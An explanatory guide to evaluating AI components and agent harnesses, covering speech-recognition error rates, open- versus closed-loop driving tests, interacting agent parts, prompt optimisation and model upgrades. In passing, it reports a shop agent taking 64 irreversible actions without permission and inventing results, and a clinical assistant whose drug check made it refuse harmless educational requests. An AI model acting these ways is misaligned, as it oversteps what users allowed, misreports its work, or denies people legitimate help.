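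A team choosing a model for a customer-service agent could run each candidate on a few dozen past requests, in a copy of its system with test accounts. Each model would keep its own history, and a reviewer would record where it made its first mistake and whether it recovered. The share of requests that the tools can't fulfil should roughly match the share among real users' requests. The team should separately count completed tasks, invented results, and irreversible actions taken without permission, because the shop agent's 64 unconfirmed actions would matter even if it had completed more tasks.

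## Choosing a speech recogniser, object detector or motion predictor

A voice agent acts on a transcript of the caller's words, and a self-driving car acts on a list of nearby objects and forecasts of where they will go. Developers usually test the parts that produce this information by comparing it with what people actually said or where things actually were. Such tests tend to give errors of the same size equal weight, although many don't change the system's next action and a few ruin it.

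### Word error rate

The usual component score for a speech recogniser is its *word error rate*, the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Sanders and Le (2004), in *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator*, give the example of a recogniser that turns "I want to recognize speech" into "I want to wreck a nice beach". It gets two of the five spoken words wrong and adds two more, so the rate is 80%.

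A lower word error rate doesn't always mean better understanding. *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy* (Wang, Acero and Chelba, 2003) tested recognisers on 469 requests for air travel information. A second program used each transcript to identify the type of request, such as a flight search, and its details, such as the departure city.

A recogniser of that period contained a language model that estimated which word sequences were likely. The researchers compared a *trigram* model, which predicts each word from the previous two, with the second program's own grammar, which covered details such as city names and dates, and the phrases around them. They tried both models with a commercial recogniser and then with one trained on travel requests.

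| Recogniser | Language model | Word error rate | Wrong request type | Wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Trigram | 8.2% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Commercial | Grammar | 12.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| Trained on travel requests | Trigram | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Trained on travel requests | Grammar | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| Correct transcript | – | – | 2.3% | 5.1% |

With either recogniser, switching from the grammar to the trigram model reduces word errors but increases misunderstandings. The grammar's errors often fell on words that didn't affect the meaning. For example, it produced "the flights from Memphis" when the caller had said "that flies from Memphis", and the second program still found the right city. The trigram model turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines", which lost the airline's name.

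The differences are small, however. The gap in request types is 11 sentences with the commercial recogniser and 14 with the one trained on travel requests, and the gap in details almost disappears with the latter. The grammar was also far too slow for live calls, taking at least 180 times as long as the speech. Word error rate was a good guide to the effect of changing the recogniser. Moving from the commercial recogniser to the one trained on travel requests reduced all three kinds of error, whichever language model was used.

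Understanding one sentence is only a step towards completing a task, and callers can correct mistakes. Sanders and Le analysed about 1,200 phone calls made in 2001 to travel-planning systems built by eight research groups. A ten-point increase in word error rate was associated with a 6.7-point drop in completion rate. A better recogniser can still be useful even though word error rate accounted for only 11% of the variation in whether calls succeeded. Each call either succeeds or fails, often for reasons unrelated to the recogniser, so even a useful improvement explains little of that variation.

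In the previous year's calls, the same ten-point rise in the error rate had gone with a 9.1-point drop in task completion. Sanders and Le attribute the change to systems that had become better at completing tasks despite errors, which would also make a better recogniser less valuable. They had expected errors in important words, such as dates and airlines, to predict failure better than errors in general, but they did not. Their explanation is that callers try to correct these mistakes, and that corrections work better when the recogniser is accurate on all words.

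### Voice agents built on language models

Many newer voice agents pass the transcript to a language model, which can often work out what a garbled sentence meant. *RealWebAssist* (2025) tested an agent that follows spoken instructions on websites. Background noise raised the word error rate from 1.4% to 28.1%, but lowered the share of tasks completed by only 1.9 percentage points. Recognition still mattered, because the agent completed few tasks even without noise. It completed 10.3% with correct transcripts and about 8.4% with the recogniser in quiet conditions, so the noise eliminated more than a fifth of its successes.

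In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) tested three speech recognisers with the same small language model. For each of 594 spoken requests, the model had to make the right tool call or recognise that none was needed.

| Transcript | Word error rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 74.9% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 73.2% |
| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 71.9% |
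| Correct transcript | – | 82.3% |

The agent was more accurate here with recognisers that had lower word error rates, but only three were tested, and neighbouring rows differ by ten requests or fewer. The researchers then took 210 correct transcripts and made one small edit at a time. Changing a negation lowered accuracy by 25.7 points, a number by 21.9 and a name by 17.1. Changing a function word such as "the" lowered it by only 2.9.

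Differences this large could easily make a recogniser with a lower word error rate spoil more requests. Suppose that, on the same set of requests, an old recogniser makes 60 errors, ten in numbers and 50 in function words, while a new one makes 50, split evenly between the two. If every error falls in a different request, the old recogniser's errors spoil about 3.6 requests and the new one's about 6.2.

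This result may differ from what Sanders and Le found about important words because their callers could correct a wrong date. Each request in the 2026 test was a single recording of synthetic speech, with nobody to notice the mistake. So the kind of word an error affects probably matters most where the agent acts without reading the details back.

*Semantic Distance* (2021) proposed an alternative to word error rate that measures how far an error shifts the meaning of a sentence. The 2026 test suggests measuring meaning helps but isn't enough. Given one edit that caused a failure and one that didn't, a predictor based on surface features, such as the number of words changed, picked out the harmful edit 62% of the time. Adding two measures of meaning raised this to 70%, and adding the role of the changed word, such as number or negation, raised it to 78%.

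A confirmation code with one wrong character is useless to the agent but hardly affects the word error rate. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks whether the recogniser got each name, date and code right. It uses this measure to find the causes of failures in systems with a separate recogniser, but doesn't count it towards a system's overall scores.

Replacing several parts at once can hide the recogniser's effect. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), which simulates phone calls, three agents with recognisers from the same family completed between 69.3% and 71.0% of calls. Switching one agent entirely to NVIDIA models cut its completion rate from 71% to 43%. In 11% of the calls, though, the new synthetic voice failed to start and the agent never answered. The agent completed only 48% of the remaining calls, and the results don't show how much of that drop came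 from the recogniser.

### Displacement error

In many self-driving systems, a detector locates cars, cyclists and pedestrians, a predictor forecasts their paths over the next few seconds, and a planner chooses the car's own path. The usual component score for a predictor is *displacement error*, the distance between a road user's predicted and actual positions. If a forecast is off by 1, 2 and 3 metres at three successive moments, the average displacement error is 2 metres and the final displacement error is 3 metres.

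Many predictors produce several possible paths for each road user, and benchmarks often score only the best of six. This makes the predictor look better than it is, because the planner has to act before anyone knows which of the six was right.

Leaderboards measure displacement error open-loop, on recordings of real traffic. The predictor receives the start of a recording, and the benchmark compares its forecast with what happened next. No car acts on the forecast, so errors don't affect what happens later, just as an agent's mistakes don't carry over in a next-turn test. In a closed-loop test, the predictor and planner drive a simulated car, and each decision changes the situation a moment later.

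Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested eight predictors with two planners in a simulator and scored the driving for safety, speed and smoothness. Average displacement error on recorded data did not correlate significantly with the driving score under either planner. The correlation was much stronger when they measured the error during the simulated drives.

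The main reason is that a car's behaviour changes what other drivers do. Suppose one predictor forecasts that a car in the next lane will slow down, so the planner pulls in front of it and its driver has to brake. With a second predictor, the planner would have waited and that driver would have carried on. A recording contains only one of these outcomes, so it can't test both predictors fairly. Tran and colleagues call this the *dynamics gap* and estimate that it accounts for 77% of the mismatch with one planner and 70% with the other. Measuring displacement error in the simulator avoids the gap, but it requires running the whole system, so a team might as well measure the driving too.

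The predictor's speed also mattered, because a slow predictor leaves the planner less time to find a good path. Displacement error doesn't measure this effect. In real time, the more sophisticated planner scored 0.753 out of 1 with a rule that assumes everyone keeps moving at the same velocity, and 0.644 with a neural network that took ten times as long to run. When the simulator ran at about a thirtieth of real speed, the planner scored 0.761 with the rule and 0.766 with the network.

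### Do larger predictors drive better?

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested three neural predictors and smaller versions of each in 50 simulated scenes, chosen because road users' paths crossed or merged. The simple planner used only each road user's most likely path, while the contingency planner prepared for several possible paths. Driving scores run from 0 to 1. Displacement errors come from recorded data and are for the best of six forecasts.

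| Predictor | Parameters, millions | Displacement error, metres | Simple planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple motion rules | – | 2.23–3.89 | 0.697 | 0.748 |
| MTR | 65.2 | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 15.2 | 0.50 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 | 0.53 | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| Autobot | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Autobot-Mini | 0.74 | 1.20 | 0.580 | 0.805 |
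| Perfect forecasts | – | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a slightly larger displacement error, but the car drove as well with MTR-Mini as with MTR under one planner and better under the other. With the contingency planner, the car caused a collision in one scene using MTR-Mini and in four using MTR. Fifty scenes are too few to establish that the smaller predictor is better, but none of the three larger predictors clearly improved the driving, despite using more computation.

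Larger differences in accuracy still mattered. Perfect forecasts gave the best score with both planners, and the contingency planner did worst with the simple motion rules. The choice of planner mattered more. Even with those rules, the contingency planner scored 0.748, about the same as the simple planner with perfect forecasts. A team using the simple planner would therefore probably gain more by replacing that planner than by buying any predictor.

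Other road users in these scenes repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so their reactions can't explain why forecast accuracy didn't match driving performance. Bouzidi and colleagues suspect the cause is forecasts that jump from one moment to the next, as Autobot's did, because the simple planner then has to keep changing its path. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between such jumps and driving performance, but they used different planners, and some planners may tolerate unstable forecasts better than others.

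### Better open-loop scores

An open-loop test can measure more than distance. NAVSIM uses recorded traffic to score the path a driving system plans for the next four seconds on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short routes where simulated traffic reacts to the car. Both benchmarks evaluate complete driving systems, not separate predictors.

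NAVSIM's aggregate score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score, compared with 0.83 for its progress measure and 0.45 for its collision measure. In a separate set of seven methods, displacement error had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving performance.

Only eight methods had complete data for the NAVSIM correlations. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.5 to 0.98 for the progress correlation of 0.90 and −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision correlation of 0.45, so we can't conclude that progress is a better guide than collisions. The eight collision scores were also all between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, and so narrow a range makes a correlation hard to detect. Among the five methods with the highest aggregate scores, the correlation between that score and closed-loop driving is only 0.6, so NAVSIM seems more useful for making a shortlist than for choosing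 from it.

SafeDrive, for example, had the best collision score of the eight and the third-best aggregate score, but came fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues blame overcautious driving, which Bench2Drive can penalise as too slow. This explanation doesn't fit their data well, because SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than two of the methods that beat it in Bench2Drive, and the version of the Bench2Drive score they used leaves out penalties for low speed.

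### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

Standard scores for object detectors may penalise a missed car equally whether it is parked far away or braking just ahead. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposes running a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output. The planner gives a probability for each place the self-driving car might be over the next few seconds. The detector's score is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, summed over time, so a perfect detector scores zero.

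Suppose the planner, given the true objects, assigns a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping. The detector then reports a car directly ahead that isn't there, and the probabilities become 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If the detector instead misses a car in a nearby car park, the probabilities don't change and the divergence is zero.

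Philion and colleagues compared their planner-based score with human judgement. They chose 75 scenes in which it differed from a standard detection score on which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. Online workers' answers matched the planner-based score in 79% of 730 responses. The percentage applies only to cases where the two scores differed, and the researchers doubted that all the workers had understood the task. It also measures opinions about danger, not whether a car drives more safely with the better-scoring detector.

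Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that a changed plan does not always mean harm and is not the only sign of it. An error might make a car pass an obstacle on the left instead of the right, which changes the plan a great deal but does no harm. Another might move the path only slightly, but into a traffic cone. An error can also bring the planner close to a bad decision without changing the path it chooses.

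Their own score measures how much an error weakens the planner's preference for the best action. Suppose a cone stands beside the car's path. The planner assigns a value of 0 to driving on and −5 to braking hard, so it prefers driving on by 5. If the detector wrongly places the cone in the path, the value of driving on falls to −10, and the planner prefers braking by 5. The error shifts the preference by 10. An error that reduced the preference from 5 to 1 would also count, though the car would still drive on.

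Ten drivers judged pairs of scenes that different scores ranked in opposite orders. When the two planner-based scores disagreed, the drivers agreed with Li and Yang's score 61% of the time. This advantage is modest, and Li and Yang worked for a self-driving company and were testing their own method.

Planner-based scores could still help a team decide when to stop improving a detector. When Li and Yang trained a detector for 15 rounds, its standard detection score tended to keep rising, but neither planner-based score improved much after the seventh round. The later detection gains may not have improved driving, although Li and Yang didn't confirm this with closed-loop driving.

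Both scores also depend on the planner. For a car that needed 30 metres to stop, Li and Yang's score treated missing an obstacle 30 metres ahead as worse than missing one 20 metres ahead, because the car would have hit the nearer one anyway. A car that can stop within 20 metres could have avoided both. Scores from two suppliers are therefore comparable only if both used the same planner, preferably the buyer's.

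Component scores can also fall when developers train a detector together with the parts that use it. Shen, Taş and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Merge*, trained a driving system called UniAD first to perceive its surroundings and then to predict and plan as well. After the second stage, the number of times it confused one tracked object with another rose from 816 to 1,381. Their redesigned version avoided this loss and also planned better, so training the parts together doesn't have to make tracking worse. But a buyer who compares detectors only by tracking score could reject one that suits the planner better.

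### What to ask for

Before looking at any supplier's figures, a buyer can estimate how much a better part could help. The way to do this is to give the existing system correct input, as the stereo-vision experiment did with correct disparities. In the test of three recognisers, correct transcripts led to a score 7.4 points higher than Whisper's transcripts did, so no recogniser was likely to add more than that. The contingency planner scored only 0.031 more with perfect forecasts than with MTR-Mini's. If the possible gain is that small, the money may be better spent elsewhere in the system.

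A buyer choosing a speech recogniser should ask for separate error rates on names, numbers, codes and negations, measured on recordings that resemble the buyer's own calls, including noisy ones. The buyer should then run complete calls with only the recogniser changed, and count the tasks completed and the times callers had to repeat themselves. A recogniser that makes a few more errors may be acceptable if the agent reads important details back before acting.

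The supplier of a detector should report errors separately by distance and direction, and for objects in the car's path. A planner-based score is also useful if the supplier can calculate it with the buyer's planner. For a predictor, the buyer needs the displacement errors of the most likely path and of the best of its six predicted paths, the running time on the car's hardware, and some measure of how much forecasts jump from one moment to the next.

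Even with these figures, the buyer needs closed-loop results with their own planner, in traffic that reacts to the car. These results should include the number of scenes and collisions, since a 2% collision rate in 50 scenes is a single crash. They should also include the same test with a constant-velocity rule in place of the predictor. A low displacement error is no reason to buy the predictor if the car drives at least as well with that rule.

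## Adding or upgrading parts of an agent

The harness around an agent's model has parts such as a system prompt, tools, a memory of earlier work, a planning step and checks on the result. Each may help when added alone, but the gains don't always add up, and an agent with every available part can do worse than a simpler one.

### How parts get in each other's way

Many parts of a harness work by adding text to the prompt. Planning instructions, notes from memory and tool results all compete for the model's attention. A weak model may follow the planning instructions but miss the fact it needs.

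Parts that help individually can also use too many turns together. Suppose an agent may take 40 turns and a task needs 30. A final check that takes eight turns fits within the limit and catches some mistakes. A second part that makes the agent check the same things would also help on its own, but it takes another eight turns, so an agent with both parts runs out of turns before it finishes.

A check that helps on one kind of task can hurt on another. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a system that answers clinicians' questions. One part checks for dangerous combinations of a drug and a patient's condition before the system writes a prescription or similar document. When they ran this check on every type of task, the score on a sample of 50 cases fell by 13.8 points because the system began refusing harmless educational requests that mentioned drugs. They fixed this by limiting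 the check to prescriptions and similar documents.

Other parts overlap without harm. If two checks catch the same ten errors, the first one added gains ten tasks and the second gains none. Removing just one of them from the finished agent also changes nothing, so a team that tested only single removals might conclude that both were useless.

Conversely, parts that don't help alone can improve an agent when combined. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes an agent with a 9-billion-parameter model, a file of lessons from earlier runs and a ledger. With both the file and the ledger, the agent scored 0.076 higher on the development tasks than the bare model. With only the ledger, it did no better than the bare model. Removing the ledger from the full agent lowered its score by 0.088, so with only the file it did worse than the bare model. A team that tested either part alone would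 probably have discarded it.

### Every combination of five parts

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) reports the most complete test of how parts combine. Liu tested a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, with all 32 combinations of five parts: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each part was a paragraph in the system prompt, so "memory" means an instruction to keep track of facts, not a separate store. The main task was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The score was F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

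Liu repeated the most important comparisons ten times, with 100 questions each. The agent with only tools scored 0.233 on average, and the agent with all five parts scored 0.177, about a quarter less. The tools-only agent scored higher in eight of the ten repeats, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (*p* = 0.023). But Liu had noticed the tools-only agent because it did best in the first repeat. Excluding that repeat weakens the evidence (*p* = 0.046).

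All ten of the larger combinations that Liu repeated scored below tools alone. But four of the differences could easily be due to chance, including those from adding only planning, only memory or only structured reasoning to tools.

The results also depend on the task and the model. Liu ran each of the other tests below only once. GSM8K is a set of school math problems, scored by the share of correct answers.

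| Model and task | Tools only | Best combination | All five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA, ten repeats | 0.233 | 0.233 (tools only) | 0.177 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.22 | 0.43 (tools, reasoning, reflection) | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, HotpotQA | 0.369 | 0.441 (tools, reflection) | 0.372 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA | 0.396 | 0.398 (all five) | 0.398 |

With Claude Haiku 4.5, the most capable of these models, the extra parts made no measurable difference. The large loss on HotpotQA is therefore a poor estimate of what a team using a current model would lose, though that team might still be paying for parts that don't improve its results.

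Liu calls the losses "cross-component interference", but the data only weakly support that name. Interference means that a part's effect depends on which other parts are present. Liu found that a model in which each part adds or subtracts a fixed amount explained 92% of the variation among the 32 scores. Allowing for interactions between pairs raised this to only 94% and made the predictions for left-out combinations worse. Planning, for example, lowered the score on average, but it also lowered it from 0.047 to 0.010 when it was the only part, so a test of planning alone could have revealed this loss.

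The simple model's good fit doesn't rule out interference either. Whether the agent had tools explains about 86% of the variation by itself, partly because the tools included the command for submitting an answer. That left little variation for anything else to explain, and the 32 scores came from single runs. The experiment is good evidence against switching on every part by default with a small model, but it can't show whether the parts interfere with each other or some of them are harmful on their own.

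It also doesn't show whether longer prompts were the problem. When Liu replaced the real parts with meaningless text of the same length, scores were about 0.03, much lower than with the real parts. But agents without tools scored about that badly too, so this test doesn't show how extra length affects an agent that otherwise works.

### Four changes to a coding agent

A test with a much stronger model also appears to show interference. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an AI system rewrite a coding agent's harness over ten rounds while keeping the agent's model, GPT-5.4, the same. They measured the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands. They then tested each of four changes separately in the original harness. One was *middleware*, code that runs between the model's steps and in this case forced a final check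 before the agent could finish.

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| New memory only | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| New tools only | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| New middleware only | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| New system prompt only | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The first three changes gained 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points separately, for a total of 11.1, but the combined harness gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the parts interact. But their comparison leaves out the new system prompt, which is in the combined harness and lost 2.3 points on its own. Including it brings the sum of the separate effects down to 8.8 points. That is 1.5 points more than the combined gain, or little more than one task, since each task is worth 1.1 points.

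The hard tasks are better evidence. On those, the agent with only the new memory beat the agent with all four changes by ten points. Lin and colleagues explain that the memory, the middleware and the system prompt each included an instruction to verify the work before finishing, so the agent used up turns on repeated checks. This explanation is plausible, but ten points is only three of the 30 tasks, and the ablation has no margins of error.

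The system prompt's 79 lines of general rules relied on the other three changes, so the prompt may have done better with them than it did alone. Only a run of the combined harness without the new prompt could show that, so the prompt's loss on its own doesn't mean the team should delete it.

The same experiment suggests why harmful additions are hard to avoid. Before each round of testing, the AI system predicted which tasks its edits would fix and which they would break. About a third of the predicted fixes happened, roughly five times the rate expected from guessing. But the system foresaw only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke, about twice the rate expected from guessing. A person or AI system proposing a new part can usually say what it is for, but knowing that is little help in finding out what else the part will do.

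### Do prompts interact?

Rewriting a prompt is the easiest upgrade, and programs can automate it by trying many versions and keeping the ones that score best. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six such methods with Claude Haiku 4.5, running each method three times on each of four tasks. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt scored lower on new questions than the plain prompt it replaced.

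The largest gains were on one task, HelpSteer2, where all six methods beat the plain prompt on average, by as much as 6.8 points. That task required ratings in a fixed format that the model could produce but didn't use unless told to. On the other three tasks, the best average gain was 1.1 points, and most methods made little difference or did slight harm. The methods had only 20 questions on which to choose a prompt, and the chosen prompts scored up to 5.6 points better on those questions than on new ones. These failures came from choosing on too little data. Interference can't explain them, because each task involved a single prompt.

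Zhang and colleagues tested interference separately, using two agents in sequence: the first processed the input and the second wrote the final answer. The researchers wrote ten prompts for each agent and ran all 100 pairs of prompts on 30 questions. They did this for three tasks with each of two models, for a total of 18,000 runs.

In a simple example of the test, two agents each have an old prompt and a new one. Suppose the system scores 60 with both old prompts, 64 with only the first agent's new prompt, and 63 with only the second's. If the prompts don't interact, the system should score 67 with both new prompts. If it scores 61, the interaction is −6, and the team would do better to install only the first agent's new prompt.

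With 100 pairs, *analysis of variance* does the same job. It splits the variation in scores into parts due to the questions, the first prompt, the second prompt, the pairing of the two prompts, and random noise. It then divides the average variation due to pairing by the average variation due to noise to get a ratio, *F*, which should be around 1 if the prompts don't interact and clearly higher if they do.

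*F* was below 1 in all six cases. Choosing the best prompt for each agent separately gave a pair that scored at most 3.3 points below the best of all 100 pairs, and part of that gap must be luck. This is evidence against the interference account and against using expensive tools to optimise all of a system's prompts together. With Claude Haiku 4.5, HotpotQA showed the weakest interaction, although the researchers had expected it to show the strongest because the second agent needs the first one's findings.

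This result is narrow, however, because the ten prompts were only different ways of asking for the same job. Neither agent's prompt ever explained more than 0.8% of the variation, so the prompts had little effect that could interact. Adding a memory or a compulsory check changes an agent's behaviour far more than rewording its instructions. *F* also averages over all 100 pairs, so it could miss a single pair that works badly together. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger interactions when agents share a memory, pass each other structured data or work in loops, or when there are more than two of them. Many agent systems in use have at least one of these features.

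Their test costs about $80, so a team can run it on its own system instead of relying on their results. They also suggest a $5 test for deciding whether to optimise a prompt at all. The team tries 10 to 20 versions on 20 questions and continues only if the best one gains more than two points. The $5 test sorted their four tasks correctly, but the best of 20 versions will often look two points better by luck, so testing it again on new questions would be safer.

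### Upgrades that worked

Replacing the model behind one agent in a workflow with a stronger one usually helps. In *IF-MAP*, Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six workflows for programming, mathematics and answering questions, with 20 agents in total, all initially running on the small model Qwen3-8B. They upgraded one agent at a time to each of five stronger models. Of the 100 upgrades, 89 raised the system score, three left it unchanged and eight lowered it by at most 1.5 points.

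All eight losses came from upgrading an agent that chooses among several candidate answers. A better chooser can't help much if the candidates are all wrong or all the same. The effect of an upgrade therefore depended greatly on which agent received it. In a workflow for short programming tasks, switching the agent that tests the code to Qwen3.7-Plus gained 21.2 points, while switching the agent that chooses among answers to the same model lost 0.2.

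To predict which agent to upgrade, Mao and colleagues varied each agent's prompt in up to ten ways and measured how much the system's score changed. Upgrading the agent whose prompt changes affected the score most raised it by an average of 7.6 to 16.4 points, depending on the new model, compared with 3.8 to 8.6 points for an agent picked at random. These upgrades started from a very weak model, so the results are little evidence about moving between neighbouring versions of a leading model.

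A complicated agent can also be far better than a simple one. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that operates Android phones, with five agents for jobs such as planning and deciding what to do next. On 90 tasks from the benchmark AndroidWorld, an early version completed 79.4%, compared with 41.7% for a single agent using the same main model. The single agent also lacked several other features, including the ability to see screenshots. With nearly all of those features, it completed 53.3%, so dividing the work among agents added about 26 points. The final version of the five-agent system averages 98.0% on the full benchmark.

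Removing any one of six other parts, such as a detector for repeated actions, changed the score by between −3.3 and +0.6 points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from chance. Yet adding such features all together raised the single agent's score by 11.7 points. This would be expected if the parts compensate for one another when one is removed, but the margins of error of about seven points could also hide several small effects.

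Better models made little difference for most of the agents. When Favreau and colleagues gave a much cheaper model to every agent except the one that makes the decisions, the score stayed at about 79%. When they gave it to the decision-maker too, the score fell to 10%.

### A new model in an old harness

Upgrading the model that runs the whole agent is a different kind of change, because the whole harness was written for the old model. Sometimes the team doesn't choose the upgrade. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents and surveyed 80 more. Some had seen an agent get better or worse after the provider updated the model, without changing anything themselves. The researchers call this "change nothing, change everything", after a similar phrase about entanglement from Sculley and colleagues.

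Interviewees also described rules and fallbacks that had compensated for a weak model but later held back a stronger one. One said such mechanisms "turned into shackles". Another expected only some parts of a harness to last, such as those that manage long contexts and verify results quickly.

These accounts are recollections rather than measurements. The interviewee who described regressions after updates said that running the same version twice could give different scores, so some of the regressions may have been due to chance.

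*AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for agents that do scientific research, comes closest to a controlled measurement. Most of its specialised agents, including ones for literature questions, data analysis and coding, did worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models. ReAct, a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, did better with GPT-5, although on most of the tests it gained no more than five points over the earlier model o3. One suggested explanation is that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this common way of working, which made it less adaptable to others. These results are evidence that the same model upgrade can improve one agent and worsen another, but they concern only one model, which is now well out of date.

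Other apparent reversals disappeared in better or larger tests. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's clinical system scored 1.65 points lower when they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a loss smaller than the margin of error. Their test had given the system only the last message of each conversation. When they gave it the whole conversation, the newer model scored higher because it was better at follow-up questions. In *DynaHarness* (2026), a robot system completed 25% of 20 trial runs with Claude Sonnet 5 as its planner and 45% with a much smaller model. In a larger test of 40 runs on other tasks, it completed 80% with Sonnet 5 and 75% with the smaller model.

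Most of the evidence favours upgrading. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that one coding harness completed 49.0% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. A harness designed around a weak model can also help a strong one. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026), researchers tuned a harness using only a weak Qwen model, whose success rate rose from 29.2% to 78.0%. The same harness raised the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 84.4% to 93.6%. Switching from Qwen to Gemini helped less with the new harness, adding 16 percentage points instead of 55.

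A harness tuned for one model may not help another. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) reports that a harness built for one model raised a second model's success on security tasks by 24.5 points but lowered a third's by 12.2. A stronger model may also improve results more in a simple harness than in an elaborate one. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 raised the score of a minimal harness by 11.5 points and that of the more elaborate Claude Code by 6.1, leaving Claude Code with the lower score. This may not hold for coding in general, because *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three harnesses, including Claude Code and a minimal one, across seven models and found that none was consistently best.

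An upgrade can raise a system's average score and still make it worse in some cases. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) found that moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average on three benchmarks, but the results got reliably worse on between 5% and 8% of the questions. The number of such losses depends partly on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested two prompts on models that judge search results, and one led to far more losses than the other in nearly every model family. Keeping the old model also means giving up correct judgements. With the better prompt, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of Llama 3's correct judgements wrong, while Llama 3 got 21.8% of Llama 3.1's correct judgements wrong.

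A team should check that the harness works with a new model before blaming the model for a lower score. *MuninAI* (2026) describes two faults, unrelated to the model's ability, that appeared after a switch from Qwen to a model from another family. The serving software added stray markers to about 3% of the tool names in the prompt, which led the model to make malformed calls. The scoring program also failed to recognise answers in bold type, so it marked correct ones as unreadable.

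If the formats are right and the score is still disappointing, the team can run the new model in a minimal harness with the same tools. If it does better there, something in the old harness is lowering its score, and the team can start by removing the rules written to work around the old model's mistakes.

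## Testing a change on the whole system

A team that has narrowed its choice to one or two replacement parts can use a swap test to find out whether they improve the system. Suppose a company has an assistant that answers customers' questions from its help pages, and is considering a new retriever. How much the company can learn from a swap test depends on which questions it chooses and how it counts the results.

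### Choosing the outcome and the tasks

Before running the test, the team should write down what counts as a success. If it waits until it has seen the results, it will be tempted to pick whichever measure favours the new retriever. It should also list anything that must not get worse, such as the cost per question or the number of customers promised a refund they aren't owed.

Measuring partial credit and counting full successes can lead to different conclusions about a system. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it. If staff check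 each answer before it goes out, partial credit is a reasonable measure, because better drafts save them time. If the system answers customers directly, the team should count acceptable answers, because a new part could raise the average score without increasing the number of acceptable answers.

The best tasks are usually recent requests from real users, in the proportions in which they arrive. In *Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks*, Bhagat, Shastry and colleagues (2025) generated tests from descriptions of how a system should behave in particular situations, and found failure rates twice as high as on datasets assembled by people. Such tests are good for finding faults, but developers should report their results separately, because mixing them with ordinary requests would make rare problems look common.

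Test conditions should also match actual use. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) compared complete retrieval systems on collections of 5,000 to 200,000 documents. A simple system ranked documents best in collections of up to 15,000, but a more elaborate one did better at 25,000 and above. At 200,000 it led by 13.7%, a statistically significant difference. A company with 200,000 help pages could therefore pick the wrong system by testing on a small sample.

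### Running both versions

The team should run the old version again instead of relying on last month's score, because a provider may have updated one of the models since then. Everything except the retriever stays the same, including the prompt, the number of passages and the time limit. If the assistant can change customers' records, the team restores those records before each run.

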